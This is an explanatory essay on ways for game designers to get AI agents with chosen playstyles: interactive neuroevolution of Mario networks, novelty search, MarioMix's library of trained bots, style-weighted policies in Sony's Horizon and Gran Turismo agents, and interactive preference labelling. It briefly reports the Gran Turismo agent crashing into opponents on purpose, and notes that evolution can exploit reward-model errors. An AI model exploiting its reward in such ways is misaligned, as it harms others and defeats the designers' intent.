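The Mario system breeds its networks with *NEAT* (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that Stanley and Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT evolves a network's structure as well as the strengths, or weights, of its connections. It starts with networks that have no hidden neurons, only direct connections from inputs to outputs. *Infinite Art Gallery* explains that a mutation can then change a weight, add a connection between existing neurons or insert a new neuron into an existing connection. Structural changes are fairly rare. In Woolley and Stanley's experiments with simulated robots, each offspring had a 5% chance of gaining a neuron, a 10% chance of gaining a connection and a 1% chance of losing one.

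Crossover is harder when two parents have different structures, because the software has to identify which parts correspond. NEAT solves this by giving every connection an *innovation number* when it first appears. Suppose one parent has connections 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the other has 1, 2, 3 and 6. NEAT matches connections 1 to 3 and gives the offspring one parent's version of each. Connections 5 and 6 have no match, and NEAT normally takes unmatched connections from the parent with the higher fitness score. If a person picked both parents, neither has a score, so the software can choose at random whether the offspring inherits each unmatched connection.

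NEAT also groups similar networks into species. A new neuron often makes a network play worse at first, because its weights still need tuning. In a species of its own, the network faces less competition and has time to improve. When a person selects the networks, however, one that plays badly but shows promise survives only if the person keeps it.

### What players bred

*Interactive Super Mario Bros Evolution* (2016), a two-page paper on the Mario system, reports that casual users with no programming knowledge could guide evolution towards a variety of behaviours. According to Mautschke, some users tried to breed a Mario that killed every enemy or collected every coin. The researchers also evolved controllers automatically, using a fitness score. The controllers that users bred travelled about as far as these, or slightly farther according to Mautschke.

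This is a good result for the people choosing by eye. Many of them were not breeding for distance, and they still got the behaviour they liked without giving up basic competence. The short paper also says that an automated approach would have had difficulty producing such variety, but comparing distances does not test that claim. The game can count dead enemies and collected coins, so a programmer could have written a score for either goal. A style such as caution would have been a harder test for an automated approach.

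*NERO*, a game developed at the University of Texas between 2003 and 2006, gives players a different kind of control over the squad of agents they train. The textbook chapter *Interactive Neuroevolution* describes how players place objects in a training area and use sliders to set what counts as fitness. The agents evolve while the player watches. At regular intervals, the software removes the worst agent among those it has tested for long enough and adds one offspring. Because only one agent changes at a time, the player hardly notices and never has to wait for a new generation.

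NERO players can easily change their minds, but they train the squad by setting sliders that define a score, rather than by picking favourites to breed. They can therefore only ask for things that have a slider. *Interactive Neuroevolution*, a university lecture (Miikkulainen, 2026), describes the players as trainers or coaches who design learning challenges.

### Behaviours that a score would have thrown away

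Evolution usually reaches a complicated behaviour through a series of simpler ones, which Woolley and Stanley call *stepping stones*. Selecting by score can discard these if they don't yet resemble the goal. Suppose a robot in a maze scores higher the closer it gets to the exit. If the correct route first leads away from the exit, selection keeps robots that drive into a dead end closer to the exit and discards those that have started on the right path. Researchers call such a score *deceptive*.

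A person can keep a behaviour because it looks promising, even if it fails. Woolley and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot that swings its legs in a useful rhythm but falls over. An observer can see that this might turn into walking, but the robot would score almost nothing if it were judged on distance. A programmer could try to write a score for the right kind of swing, but would first have to know which kinds lead to walking.

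Advocates of breeding by hand draw their most striking evidence from *Picbreeder*, a website where people breed pictures. A user chooses from 15 pictures at a time and can publish the result for others to develop further. Users produced a recognisable skull in 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley then had the same evolutionary algorithm search for the skull automatically. It failed in all 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each.

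Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the meaning of such results is controversial. The users had not set out to make a skull, and they might also have failed if someone had asked them for one at the start. The experiment shows that selecting for similarity to a target can be a poor way to reach it, but it doesn't show that people can breed any target they choose. It therefore supports breeding by hand more for a designer who is looking for interesting behaviour than for one who already wants a cautious Mario.

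### The problem of fatigue

The main objection to interactive evolution is that people get tired. Takagi called fatigue the biggest remaining problem and found that a session usually lasts 10 or 20 generations at most, while an automated search can run for thousands. At nine clips per generation, a person would see only 180 behaviours in 20 generations.

Behaviour is particularly tiring to judge because it takes time to watch. A person can see a page of still pictures at once, but has to compare clips from memory. Takagi thought people could compare moving images side by side to some extent, but only two at a time. One proposal was therefore a knockout tournament, which needs n − 1 comparisons to find a winner among n candidates. It ranks the others unreliably, since a strong candidate may lose to the eventual winner in the first round.

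Picking favourites is less tiring than scoring every candidate, though it gives the search less information. If people do give scores, a scale of five or seven levels tires them less than a scale of 100. The coarser scale slows evolution, but in simulations the slowdown became significant only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time most people would have stopped.

Many tasks also need few generations, because the person will accept any of a broad range of good results. In one project in Takagi's survey, children bred the neural networks of Lego robots by choosing the robots that moved in the most interesting way. A population of nine robots produced interesting movement after five to seven generations. But "interesting" is an easy standard to meet, and a designer with a specific style in mind may need many more generations.

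### Letting the computer explore between picks

Woolley and Stanley reduced the person's work with *novelty search*, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from those before them. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μ_k)]

Here μ₁ to μ_k are the nearest behaviours, and d is the distance between two behaviours. In the maze experiments, d was the distance between two robots' final positions, and k was 15. A robot therefore scored highly for reaching a new part of the maze, whether or not that part was near the exit.

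The user saw 12 robots at a time, each shown as a trail through the maze. After picking some, the user chose one of three operations. *Step* bred the next generation in the usual way. *Novelty* ran a novelty search from the picks in the background until it had at least 12 new behaviours to show. *Optimize* ran an ordinary search for robots that got closer to the exit, which was useful once a robot had nearly reached it.

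Six users, all familiar with evolutionary algorithms, each bred five successful robots for a medium maze and five for a hard one. The researchers compared these 30 runs per maze with 30 runs of each automated method. They counted the average number of robots that each method had to test before one reached the exit:

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| User's picks with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
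| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Score for closeness to the exit | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |
| Score for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |

Users averaged about 30 choices per run, though the number varied widely. They chose Novelty most often, for 48% of their choices in the medium maze and 59% in the hard one. Including time spent waiting for them, an average run took about five minutes in the medium maze and under seven in the hard one, roughly three times as fast as novelty search alone.

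Woolley and Stanley tested whether the users' advantage came from being able to see the whole maze. A search using the score for following the correct route, which rewarded robots for passing a series of waypoints, still needed more than three times as many tests as the users did. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also noticed subtler signs, such as a smooth path or an unnecessary loop.

The experiment is good evidence that a few dozen picks can replace a lot of automated search, but it avoided two difficulties that a game designer would face. Users didn't have to watch any clips, because a trail shows a robot's entire run in a single still picture. The exit also gave everyone the same measurable goal, which the Optimize button relied on. A designer who wanted a cautious Mario would have no such score for the button to use, and would also have to decide how novelty search should measure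 the difference between two ways of playing.

### Steering through a range of good solutions

Quality diversity offers another way to give people better candidates. A well-known algorithm of this kind, *MAP-Elites*, divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best solution it finds in each cell. For Mario, one axis might be the number of coins he collects and the other his average distance from enemies. The result is a map of different ways to play.

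Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis made this search interactive in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023). As Liapis explains in *Computer-Aided Design*, an overview of his research, the user sees alternatives from a small window of the map. When the user picks one, the window centres on it. The software then breeds new solutions from parents inside the window and shows a fresh sample. The user can thus move across the map while the software improves the solutions nearby.

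The researchers tested the method on architectural layouts, so it is unclear how well it would work for behaviours. It also needs more preparation than plain breeding, because someone has to choose the axes and define what makes one solution better than another in the same cell. A designer could use it to find a Mario that keeps a certain distance from enemies, but moving the window won't help much in finding one that hesitates sensibly if no axis measures hesitation.

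Two related methods deal with other weaknesses of quality diversity. *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity* (2019) points out that random mutation can carry a population away from the solutions a user selected. Its method models the selection and penalises candidates that stray from it. In *Bayesian Quality Diversity Search* (Kent and Branke, 2023), the user marks interesting regions of the map and specifies a target behaviour. This found better solutions much more quickly than choosing a favourite from a finished MAP-Elites map, but a simulated user made the decisions.

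### A learned stand-in for the user

Software can also learn to predict the user's choices and make some of them itself. One system in Takagi's survey predicted scores for 200 candidates and showed the user only the best ten. Another taught a miniature robot to avoid obstacles. When the robot did something wrong, the user shone a light on its sensors. The software built a model of the user from these reactions, and evolution then continued with the model in the user's place.

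Hornby and Bongard (2012) described a system in *The Approximate User* that keeps refining a model of the user's preferences and uses it to drive the search. They compared two ways of building the model. In *Combining fitness-based search and user modeling in evolutionary robotics*, Bongard and Hornby (2013) used the user model alongside an ordinary fitness score. Liapis and three colleagues (2013) presented *Rank-based Interactive Evolution*, which learns from how users rank candidates. They used it to create maps for strategy games, and in tests with artificial users it was faster and more robust than standard interactive evolution.

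Better prediction doesn't always make the work less tiring. Takagi describes a display that arranged candidates by predicted score. The predictions did well in simulation, but there was no significant reduction in fatigue when people tested it. Scores are hard to predict partly because people judge each candidate relative to the others in its generation, so the same behaviour may get a high score early on and a low one later. In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006) tested predictors on a real design problem, a part for a micromachine. One predictor had only four simple rules, but the features that matter in a mechanical part may be easier to list than those that make Mario look cautious.

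A learned stand-in for the breeder removes some of the original reasons for breeding by hand. It is a reward model, and evolution can exploit its errors just as reinforcement learning can. It also makes it harder for the breeder to change their mind, because it has learned from their old choices. The breeder can limit both problems by using the model for a few generations and then looking at the results again, but this means making more choices by hand.

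### Small networks and large ones

The successes in breeding behaviour come from very small networks. The Mario network's 15 inputs and six outputs allow 90 direct connections. The networks of Woolley and Stanley's robots started with 22 connections, and those that users bred averaged fewer than one hidden neuron. Current game-playing policies can have millions of weights, and none of these experiments shows that a person can breed a network of that size from scratch. Miikkulainen's February 2026 lecture still presents NERO as a pioneering example of the field.

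Scaling up seems difficult because each choice provides little information. Picking one clip out of nine provides at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so 20 rounds provide at most about 63 bits. That may be enough to choose among many kinds of behaviour, but it can't determine millions of weights. Most of the policy's skill has to come from somewhere else, such as automatic search or earlier training. In a 2014 paper that Liapis lists in his overview, Risi and colleagues proposed sharing the work among many people online, as Picbreeder does, but they presented only first results.

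Another solution is to train a large network in advance and breed only its input. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) does this with an image generator trained on a single class of pictures, such as faces or shoes. Every candidate is then likely to resemble that class, so the person spends less time rejecting useless ones. *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) applies the idea to levels for *Super Mario Bros.* and *The Legend of Zelda*. Users see 20 levels at a time, adjust how much each generation mutates, and can replace levels with random new ones if the search gets stuck.

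These systems breed pictures and levels, but the same approach could in principle work for behaviour. The *Horizon Forbidden West* agent changes its style according to eighteen weights, which a designer could breed instead of setting by hand. A language model could also write new candidates in place of random mutation. Either way, the designer has to wait for each new generation. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi avoid this delay in MarioMix by letting designers pick from behaviours trained in advance.

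## The case for picking from behaviours trained in advance

Labelling and breeding both make the designer wait between choices or judge an agent that is still changing. If engineers finish training the behaviours beforehand, the designer only has to choose among them. Each choice takes effect at once, and the Mario in the clip has the same policy as the Mario that will go into the game.

The designer therefore judges the finished policy. Picking from a library requires no further training and no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. Network size also matters less than in breeding, because the designer can select a large network that already works with a single pick.

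In return, the designer gives up any behaviour the engineers did not train. How much that matters depends on what the library contains and how easily the designer can search it.

### How MarioMix builds and searches its library

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi filled the MarioMix library by writing 11 reward functions by hand. They started from four traits: how fast Mario finishes a level, how he deals with enemies, how he treats coins and how often he jumps. For each trait they wrote rewards for two extremes, such as avoiding enemies as much as possible and trying to kill them. They then combined the traits into 11 distinct playstyles. Choosing one extreme for each trait gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so the library can't cover even all of these, and it has few playstyles in between.

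The researchers trained the bots with *model-based* reinforcement learning, which uses a model of how the game responds to each action. The model stays valid when the reward function changes, so they could add a playstyle without retraining the bot from scratch.

To make the library searchable, MarioMix stores a profile of each playstyle. The profile records how often the bot uses each of its actions and how often it visits each situation in the game. The software compares two playstyles by the mean squared error between their profiles:

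D(p, q) = (1/n) × [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (p_n − q_n)²]

Here p₁ to p_n are the frequencies in one profile, and q₁ to q_n are the matching frequencies in the other. Suppose a profile contained only walking, running and jumping. A designer plays a stretch of the level and walks 60% of the time, runs 10% and jumps 30%. A slow bot with 50%, 10% and 40% has a distance of (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.007, from the designer's profile. A fast bot with 10%, 70% and 20% has a distance of (0.25 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.21. MarioMix would offer the slow bot because its distance is smaller.

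The profile leaves out the order of events and doesn't link the bot's actions to the situations in which it took them. The software can find a Mario who walks a lot and jumps rarely, but it can't search for a particular sequence of moves, such as a turtle shell trick that one developer in the user study asked for.

#### Putting a level together

The designer splits the level into 3, 5 or 10 segments and chooses one to work on. MarioMix then shows clips of two randomly chosen playstyles. The designer can watch the clips side by side or play either one at full size, and can assign a playstyle to the segment with one click.

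If neither clip looks right, the designer can search in two ways. The "more" button shows the playstyle in the library closest to one the designer likes. With "from demonstration", the designer takes control of Mario and plays until he dies or the designer closes the window. MarioMix then computes a profile of that performance and offers the two playstyles that match it best. The demonstration is only a search query, so it doesn't have to be skilful enough to train an agent.

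A designer who cares about only a few segments can let the software fill in the rest by repeating the designer's earlier choices. The designer can then watch Mario play the whole level, or one segment of it, and replace anything that looks wrong. This review is useful because Mario may enter a segment faster, or from a different height, than he did in the clip of that playstyle.

Segments let a designer get more behaviours from a small library. With 11 playstyles and five segments, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible mixtures. A designer can have Mario sprint through the empty parts of a level and slow down near enemies, even if no single bot in the library does both. But every mixture is made from the same 11 playstyles, so a designer can't use segments to get a kind of hesitation that none of the bots has.

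Shorter segments give the designer more control but less behaviour to judge in each clip. Clips last 8.7 seconds on average when a level is split into three segments, 5.2 seconds with five and 2.5 seconds with ten. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list these lengths in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, because a level would then last 7.5 seconds when split into three and 87 seconds when split into ten. With the order corrected, a level lasts about 26 seconds in each case.

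### What two developers made of it

The user study had two participants, both professional game developers with no background in academic machine learning. They worked remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic. After a short demonstration, each created mixtures of behaviour for three levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, imagining that the bots would test the game automatically. They spent 40 to 60 minutes with the tool, then answered a survey and gave further comments by phone and email.

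The survey asked the two participants how close the bots came to what they had envisioned. The options were "not similar at all", "some resemblance", "very similar" and "a perfect match", and the participants chose only the middle two. Both said they would like such a tool for the game they were developing. They also found it entertaining to judge bots by watching short clips.

The two developers ended up working in much the same way. They tried all three segment lengths and settled on five segments per level, because ten made the clips too short to show a playstyle and three gave too little control. For each segment they looked at the default suggestions first, then pressed "more" a few times, and used a demonstration only when that failed. Comparing clips side by side gave them a quick first impression and made unwanted traits easy to spot, but they watched clips one at a time when looking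 for a particular feature.

The "more" button also showed them playstyles they hadn't thought suitable for testing. This supports the idea that designers form part of their intent while watching. A designer who starts out wanting a cautious Mario may find that a slow, coin-collecting one reveals more about the level.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call the results promising but preliminary, and name several limits. The library is too small to offer much variety. The developers wanted more precise behaviour at certain points in a level, and wanted to set the segment boundaries themselves. Adapting MarioMix to another game would require an expert in machine learning, and the researchers would still have to test it with other genres and more professionals.

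The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the developers would have done worse by labelling clips, breeding bots or adjusting a few settings. It measured success only by the developers' opinions of bots they had just made. The library was also too small to test the search functions seriously. At 26 seconds per level, a designer could watch all 11 bots play an entire level in less than five minutes and remember the best one. Searching by similarity or demonstration would matter much more in a library of a thousand policies, which would be too many for anyone to watch.

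### One policy with many styles

A larger library needs more training runs and still has gaps between its entries. An alternative is to train a single policy that takes the desired style as an input. The designer can then choose from a continuous range of styles, and can ask for a Mario slightly more cautious than the last one.

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022), in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, trained such an agent, called CARI, for a turn-based shooter they had built. Its reward function has seven weights, for events such as stabbing an enemy, taking damage and winning, and for the distance between teammates. At the start of each training game, the software draws new weights at random and adds them to what the agent observes. Observing the weights lets the agent learn which moves suit them, even though the same move in the same situation can earn different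 rewards from one game to the next.

The alternative was to train a separate agent for each extreme style, such as a sniper or a knife fighter. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues report that the single agent could outperform these specialists at their own styles. It also covers the styles between those extremes, where the researchers expect most real players to be. The ranges they chose allow about 113 billion combinations of weights, although many must produce much the same play.

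#### A worked example with two styles

Sony's coachable agents apply the same idea to large commercial games. Capobianco and colleagues separate the task, which stays fixed, from the styles, which the user controls:

r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + θ₁r₁(s, a) + θ₂r₂(s, a) + … + θ_N r_N(s, a)

Here r_task is the reward for doing the task, r₁ to r_N are the style rewards, and θ₁ to θ_N are their weights. A positive weight encourages a style, a negative weight discourages it, and zero means the user has no preference.

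Suppose a Mario policy has two style weights, one for coins and one for caution. The coin reward is 1 for each coin, and the caution reward is −1 for each second spent close to an enemy. In one stretch of a level, Mario has three options:

| Route | Task reward | Coins | Seconds near an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush through | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Collect all the coins | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Wait for the enemies to pass | 6 | 1 | 0 |

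With both weights at 0, rushing scores highest. If the designer sets the coin weight to 1 and the caution weight to 0, the totals are 11, 13 and 7, so Mario collects the coins. If the coin weight is 0 and the caution weight is 2, the totals are 2, 0 and 6, so he waits.

The two styles conflict when both are active. With a coin weight of 1 and a caution weight of 2, the totals are 3, 5 and 7, and Mario still waits. When the designer raises the coin weight to 2, the totals become 4, 10 and 8, and he goes for the coins despite the enemies. A designer raising the coin weight slowly would see Mario keep waiting until it passed 1.5, then suddenly go for the coins. Because behaviour can change abruptly even when the control moves smoothly, the designer has to watch the result at each setting, as with a library.

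#### Training for every style at once

The *Horizon Forbidden West* policy has to learn 18 styles: close combat, traps, six weapons, seven elemental effects such as fire and frost, and the removal of three kinds of machine part. For each training fight, the software sets a weight for every style and keeps the weights fixed until the fight ends. In 87% of fights only one style is active, with a weight drawn at random from its range. In 10% the software draws all 18 weights independently, and in the remaining 3% it sets them all to zero.

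The policy can learn about several styles from one fight. The style weights affect the reward but not the game, so the software can calculate the reward a recorded moment would have received under different weights. Capobianco and colleagues call this *task impersonation*. At each training step, they score every sampled moment under its original weights and under four other sets. The agent can thus learn what happens when it lays a trap even from a fight in which it was supposed to use fire.

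A full training run took about three days on one H100 graphics processor, with 100 workers playing the game to supply experience. The policy has roughly 11 million connections between its hidden layers alone, far more than the Mario networks that players bred. The user does none of this training and only has to change a number.

### Style against success in two commercial games

To measure how well the *Horizon* agent followed requests, Capobianco and colleagues trained five policies from different random starts. They tested each one in three locations against 19 kinds of machine, usually with the requested style at about 95% of its maximum weight. The *style score* is the share of damage the agent dealt in the requested way or, for part removal, the share of the relevant parts it removed.

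| Requested style | Style score | Fights won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Close combat | 0.90 | 83% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 92% |
| One of six weapons | 0.98 to 1.00 | 88% to 99% |
| Acid, adhesive, fire or frost | 0.84 to 0.85 | 94% to 99% |
| Purgewater | 0.73 | 97% |
| Plasma | 0.48 | 94% |
| Shock | 0.41 | 99% |
| Removing one kind of part | 0.37 to 0.60 | 94% to 97% |

Requests for a weapon worked almost perfectly. The elemental styles were harder because damage counts only while the machine is in the right state, such as burning, which the agent must first cause. The results are also averages over all 19 machines, and the agent won only about 60% of its fights against the toughest one. The 83% win rate for close combat is well above the 40% it fell to when the researchers swept through the range of weights, and they don't explain the difference.

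The agent could also learn to avoid a style. By default, it relied heavily on the Skykiller, a weapon that fires explosive spikes. With a negative weight on that weapon, it switched to others and still won 97% of its fights.

Capobianco and colleagues trained specialists for five of the styles to test whether a shared policy does worse than one devoted to a single style. The specialists in close combat, traps and the Icestorm Boltblaster, one of the weapons, each won three percentage points more fights than the shared policy, but their style scores barely improved. The shock specialist scored 0.56 for style, compared with 0.41 for the shared policy, but won only 71% of its fights, compared with 99%. The specialist in removing canisters did worse on both measures. Since specialising helped so little in close combat, most of the fights lost there seem to come from the style itself, because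 fighting a huge machine with a spear is difficult however the agent trains.

When the researchers changed the requested weapon during a fight, the agent selected the new one after an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds. They also combined a weapon or traps with an elemental effect, although the policy had almost never been trained with exactly two styles active. The requested weapon or trap did the most damage of its group in 15 of 16 combinations, and the requested element did so in 12. A designer can therefore get some combinations without training the agent on them specifically, at least where the styles don't conflict.

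#### Which parts of the training mattered

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time, trained each version five times, and tested the resulting policies on the two most difficult machines. Drawing all the weights independently in every fight made the agent much worse. With so many styles active at once, the requests often contradict each other, and the agent learns little about any one style.

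Training on one style at a time, always at the weight used in the test, also did worse than drawing the weight from a range. This result is more surprising, because training at the test weight should have been the most direct preparation. Practising mild and strong versions of a style apparently helps the agent learn the strong one. Drawing the weight from a range therefore gives a designer both intermediate settings and better results at the extremes.

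Without task impersonation, both the style score and the win rate dropped considerably. One extra set of weights recovered part of the loss, and four sets did better. A simpler version of the learning algorithm reduced the win rate only slightly, and storing experience separately for each style made almost no difference.

#### Saving tyres and keeping a distance

Capobianco and colleagues gave their *Gran Turismo 7* racing agent adjustable penalties for tyre wear and fuel use. Raising either penalty could delay the next pit stop by as much as 60%, and the most economical driving added 2 to 3 seconds to each lap. These figures come from one car on one track, with tyre wear or fuel use accelerated. Giving the tyre penalty a negative weight rewarded wear and made the agent drift through corners.

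Their control for aggressiveness comes closer to what the designer of a cautious Mario needs. The user sets the gap the car should keep from its opponents, up to 2 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways, instead of a weight. If the sideways gap is 0.75 metres and an opponent is 0.5 metres away, the agent receives a penalty of 0.25. Agents with small gaps gained or defended more places, won more often and collided more. Agents with large gaps drove timidly and backed away when another car approached.

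These tests show that an agent can follow a wide range of numerical requests with a moderate loss in performance. A program made every request and calculated every score, and Capobianco and colleagues report no user study, so the tests don't show whether designers can use the controls to get the behaviour they have in mind. Eighteen weights may also be too many to adjust by hand. If so, a tool could sample some settings and show the designer clips from each, as MarioMix does with its library.

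### Asking for a result instead of a weight

A weight has no obvious meaning to a designer. Setting the coin weight to 1.5 doesn't mean that Mario will collect any particular number of coins. In *UBCL*, the user instead specifies the behaviour itself as a list of values between 0 and 1. The policy observes the target values b* and its current values b, and at each step t it receives a reward for moving closer:

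r_t = λ × (‖b_{t−1} − b*‖ − ‖b_t − b*‖) / ‖b*‖

The double bars stand for length, so ‖b_t − b*‖ is the remaining distance to the target, and λ is a scaling factor, set to 10. Suppose the target is 0.3 for coins and 0.4 for movement, a vector of length 0.5. A step that reduces the distance from 0.50 to 0.45 earns a reward of 10 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 1. An agent that starts from zero can collect at most 10 in total, whatever the target. Without the division by ‖b*‖, targets with large values would offer more reward, and training would favour extreme behaviour.

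The test game was a two-against-two contest in a grid arena. Six values described a player: the shares of the score from coins, diamonds and kills, the total score, the distance from the teammate and the proportion of the map visited. The policy trained on a consumer graphics card for the equivalent of 5,500 hours of play. It generally came close to its targets for the score, but was less accurate for the distance from a teammate, who had a different target. It also tended to move around more than the user asked.

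The researchers trained a version of CARI in the same game for comparison. Its behaviour clustered near the extremes, while the *UBCL* policy also covered the range between them. This is evidence that targets work better than weights for a designer who wants a moderately cautious Mario, but it comes from one small game made by the researchers who proposed the method.

Target values also make it possible to copy real players, because a game can calculate the same six numbers for a person. CARMI, the successor to CARI, was already meant to do this. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) gave it relative measures of play as input so that it could reproduce human playstyles even on levels it had not seen before.

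### Experts still have to write the rewards

People pick from trained behaviours because they can't write down what they want. But researchers wrote a reward for each of the 11 playstyles in MarioMix and each of the 18 styles in *Horizon*. If nobody can define sensible hesitation, it isn't clear how researchers would train a Mario who hesitates sensibly for the library.

A library reward only has to produce behaviour that a designer will recognise as right, and an engineer can try many rough versions. A formula that penalises closeness to enemies is a poor definition of caution, but at some weight it may produce a Mario who looks cautious, and the designer can find that Mario by eye. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues accept that an expert has to choose which events count and a range for each weight. But they argue that someone has to find the right weights in any use of reinforcement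 learning, and that their method lets people do this after training, without a new run for every attempt. They also think that data from human players could eventually set the ranges.

This answer works when the right behaviour lies within the ranges. If caution depends on something that no reward measures, such as how long Mario looks at a gap before jumping, changing the weights is unlikely to produce it. *UBCL* acknowledges the same limitation. Its six values restrict the playstyles that the policy can represent, and they leave out qualities such as smoothness of movement and the timing of decisions.

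Writing the rewards is also more work than you would expect from a list of styles. Capobianco and colleagues say style rewards "must be carefully designed". Their trap style needed a bonus for luring a machine into a trap and a penalty for standing too close to one, as well as credit for the damage. The maximum weight for the Icestorm Boltblaster is 100 times that for the Skykiller, presumably because the agent would otherwise have little reason to use the weaker weapon. When they trained a simulated humanoid to walk with a chosen step length, they had to add rules to stop it taking tiny vibrating steps.

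According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the racing agent they built on had a reward function with eight components that took years to design. A week before its first exhibition race in 2021, the agent was crashing into opponents on purpose. Testers at the game's developer warned that this would get it disqualified, and the team had to redesign the reward and train new agents within the week. Good sportsmanship was hard to specify because human stewards judge it case by case from replays.

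Language models may do some of this work. Sony AI describes the system by Ma and colleagues as a way to automate reward design when people can state the objective in words. An engineer could use such a system to fill a library with many more playstyles than anyone would write by hand. But if the designer can't describe a style, the prompt is as hard to write as the reward, and the designer still has to hope that one of the results happens to match.

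Another option is to learn the style rewards from examples of play. *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues, 2023) trained a single policy with an extra input that selects a persona, and used imitation to learn the personas because rewards often can't express a human playstyle. To get a cautious persona this way, someone has to provide enough examples of cautious play instead of defining caution. Software could also learn from people's judgements which differences between behaviours matter, and fill the library with behaviours that differ in those ways.

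## The case for combining selection and labels

Selection lets a designer control which behaviours they look at, while a label affects how the reward model scores even clips the designer never sees. Several research teams have tried to combine these advantages by letting the person steer what they compare and using a learned component to generalise each choice to behaviours the person hasn't seen.

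That component can be a reward model that learns from clips the person chooses. It can be a language model that turns each pick into new reward functions. Or it can be a learned measure of how behaviours differ, which the software uses to offer the person more useful candidates.

### Choosing which clips to label

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that people should be able to choose their own comparisons. They give the example of a simulated robot that should walk forward but mostly falls over early in training. If the person labelling only compares clips of it standing with clips of it lying on the ground, the reward model learns that standing is good, and the robot stands still. Comparing crawling forward with lying still would teach the reward model more, but in the usual labelling loop the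 person can't ask for that comparison.

*An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier prototype that gave people some of this control. A person lands a spacecraft in the game *Lunar Lander* by repeatedly choosing among short simulated continuations, each produced by a simple policy, such as one that steadies the descent or one that flies left. The chosen clip becomes the next part of the landing, and the reward model learns that the person preferred it to the others. Eight guided landings, which took about 15 minutes, produced a policy that landed successfully in over 90% of attempts.

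With 15 minutes of ordinary labelling, only one of three training runs succeeded. In the other two, the agent learned to hover, so it never produced the clips the person needed to see. But the comparison leaves out about an hour the person had already spent creating the simple policies.

#### Comparing whole groups

Kompatscher and colleagues instead show all the clips from a round of training in a ring-shaped chart. The software first measures how similar the clips are, stretching them in time so that slow and fast versions of the same movement match. It then merges similar clips into small groups and similar groups into larger ones, a technique called *hierarchical clustering*. The user clicks on two groups, watches their videos, removes any clip that doesn't belong and marks the group that comes closer to the desired behaviour.

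Coloured lines across the chart show the comparisons the user has already made, and grey lines suggest new ones. To find suggestions, the software trains three reward models, much like the ensemble of the 2017 method, and gives each pair of groups a score:

s = v_between / (r × v_within + ε)

Here v_between measures how much the reward models disagree about pairs with one clip from each group, and v_within measures their disagreement about pairs inside a group. The ratio r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If v_between is 0.6 and v_within is 0.2, two groups of equal size score 3, but groups of six and three clips score 1.5. The software therefore suggests groups that are uniform, similar in size and hard for the reward models to rank against each other. The user can ignore the suggestions.

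Each choice between groups produces several preference labels. Pairing every clip in a group of m with every clip in a group of n would give m × n labels, but training often got stuck on mediocre policies when the team tried this. The software therefore samples only max(m, n) pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. For example, groups of six and four clips give six labels instead of 24.

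#### A simulated user who knew the answer

To test the method on six simulated tasks, Kompatscher and colleagues wrote three programs to stand in for the user. One compared the pairs the software suggested, one compared the groups it suggested, and one chose its own groups. The researchers trained five policies per task with each program.

The program that chose its own groups did best. Its policies beat those trained on pairs in all six tasks, and the team reports a 69% higher average return after rescaling the results to make the tasks comparable. This figure is probably a difference on the rescaled scale, not a relative increase, because the team's other two differences (41.3% between suggested groups and pairs, and 28.04% between chosen and suggested groups) add up to 69.34%.

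The program also had an advantage that no real user would have. It knew the true reward of every clip and used it to choose comparisons spread evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. A person has to open each group to find out what is in it. The programs also produced different numbers of labels, so the team repeated the test with the same number for each:

| What the program compared | Labels in the main test | Rescaled return with equal labels |
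|---|---|---|
| Pairs suggested by software | 400 | 0.58 |
| Groups suggested by software | 1,209 | 0.00 |
| Groups chosen by true reward | 690 | 0.92 |

When the methods were compared on the same number of labels, the program that chose its own groups still came first, but its lead over pairs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078). Suggested groups did worse than suggested pairs. Grouping therefore seems to help mainly by producing more labels per decision. Choosing the groups also seems to make each label more useful, at least when the chooser already knows which behaviours are good.

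#### Ten people try it

The team then asked ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning to give feedback for 21 minutes on each interface. Like the contractors in 2017, they preferred whichever Hopper robot moved further to the right. They gave 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The policies trained on group feedback also earned a higher average reward (1,043 against 648), but with only ten participants this difference could be due to chance.

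The 86.7% figure counts labels, and one choice between groups produces several labels, so people could have given more labels while making fewer judgements. The study is also a weak test of free choice, because the researchers told participants to follow the software's suggestions two-thirds of the time. Participants found the group interface more efficient and more useful but harder to use, and the person who trained the study's best policy called it "more cognitively demanding" than comparing pairs.

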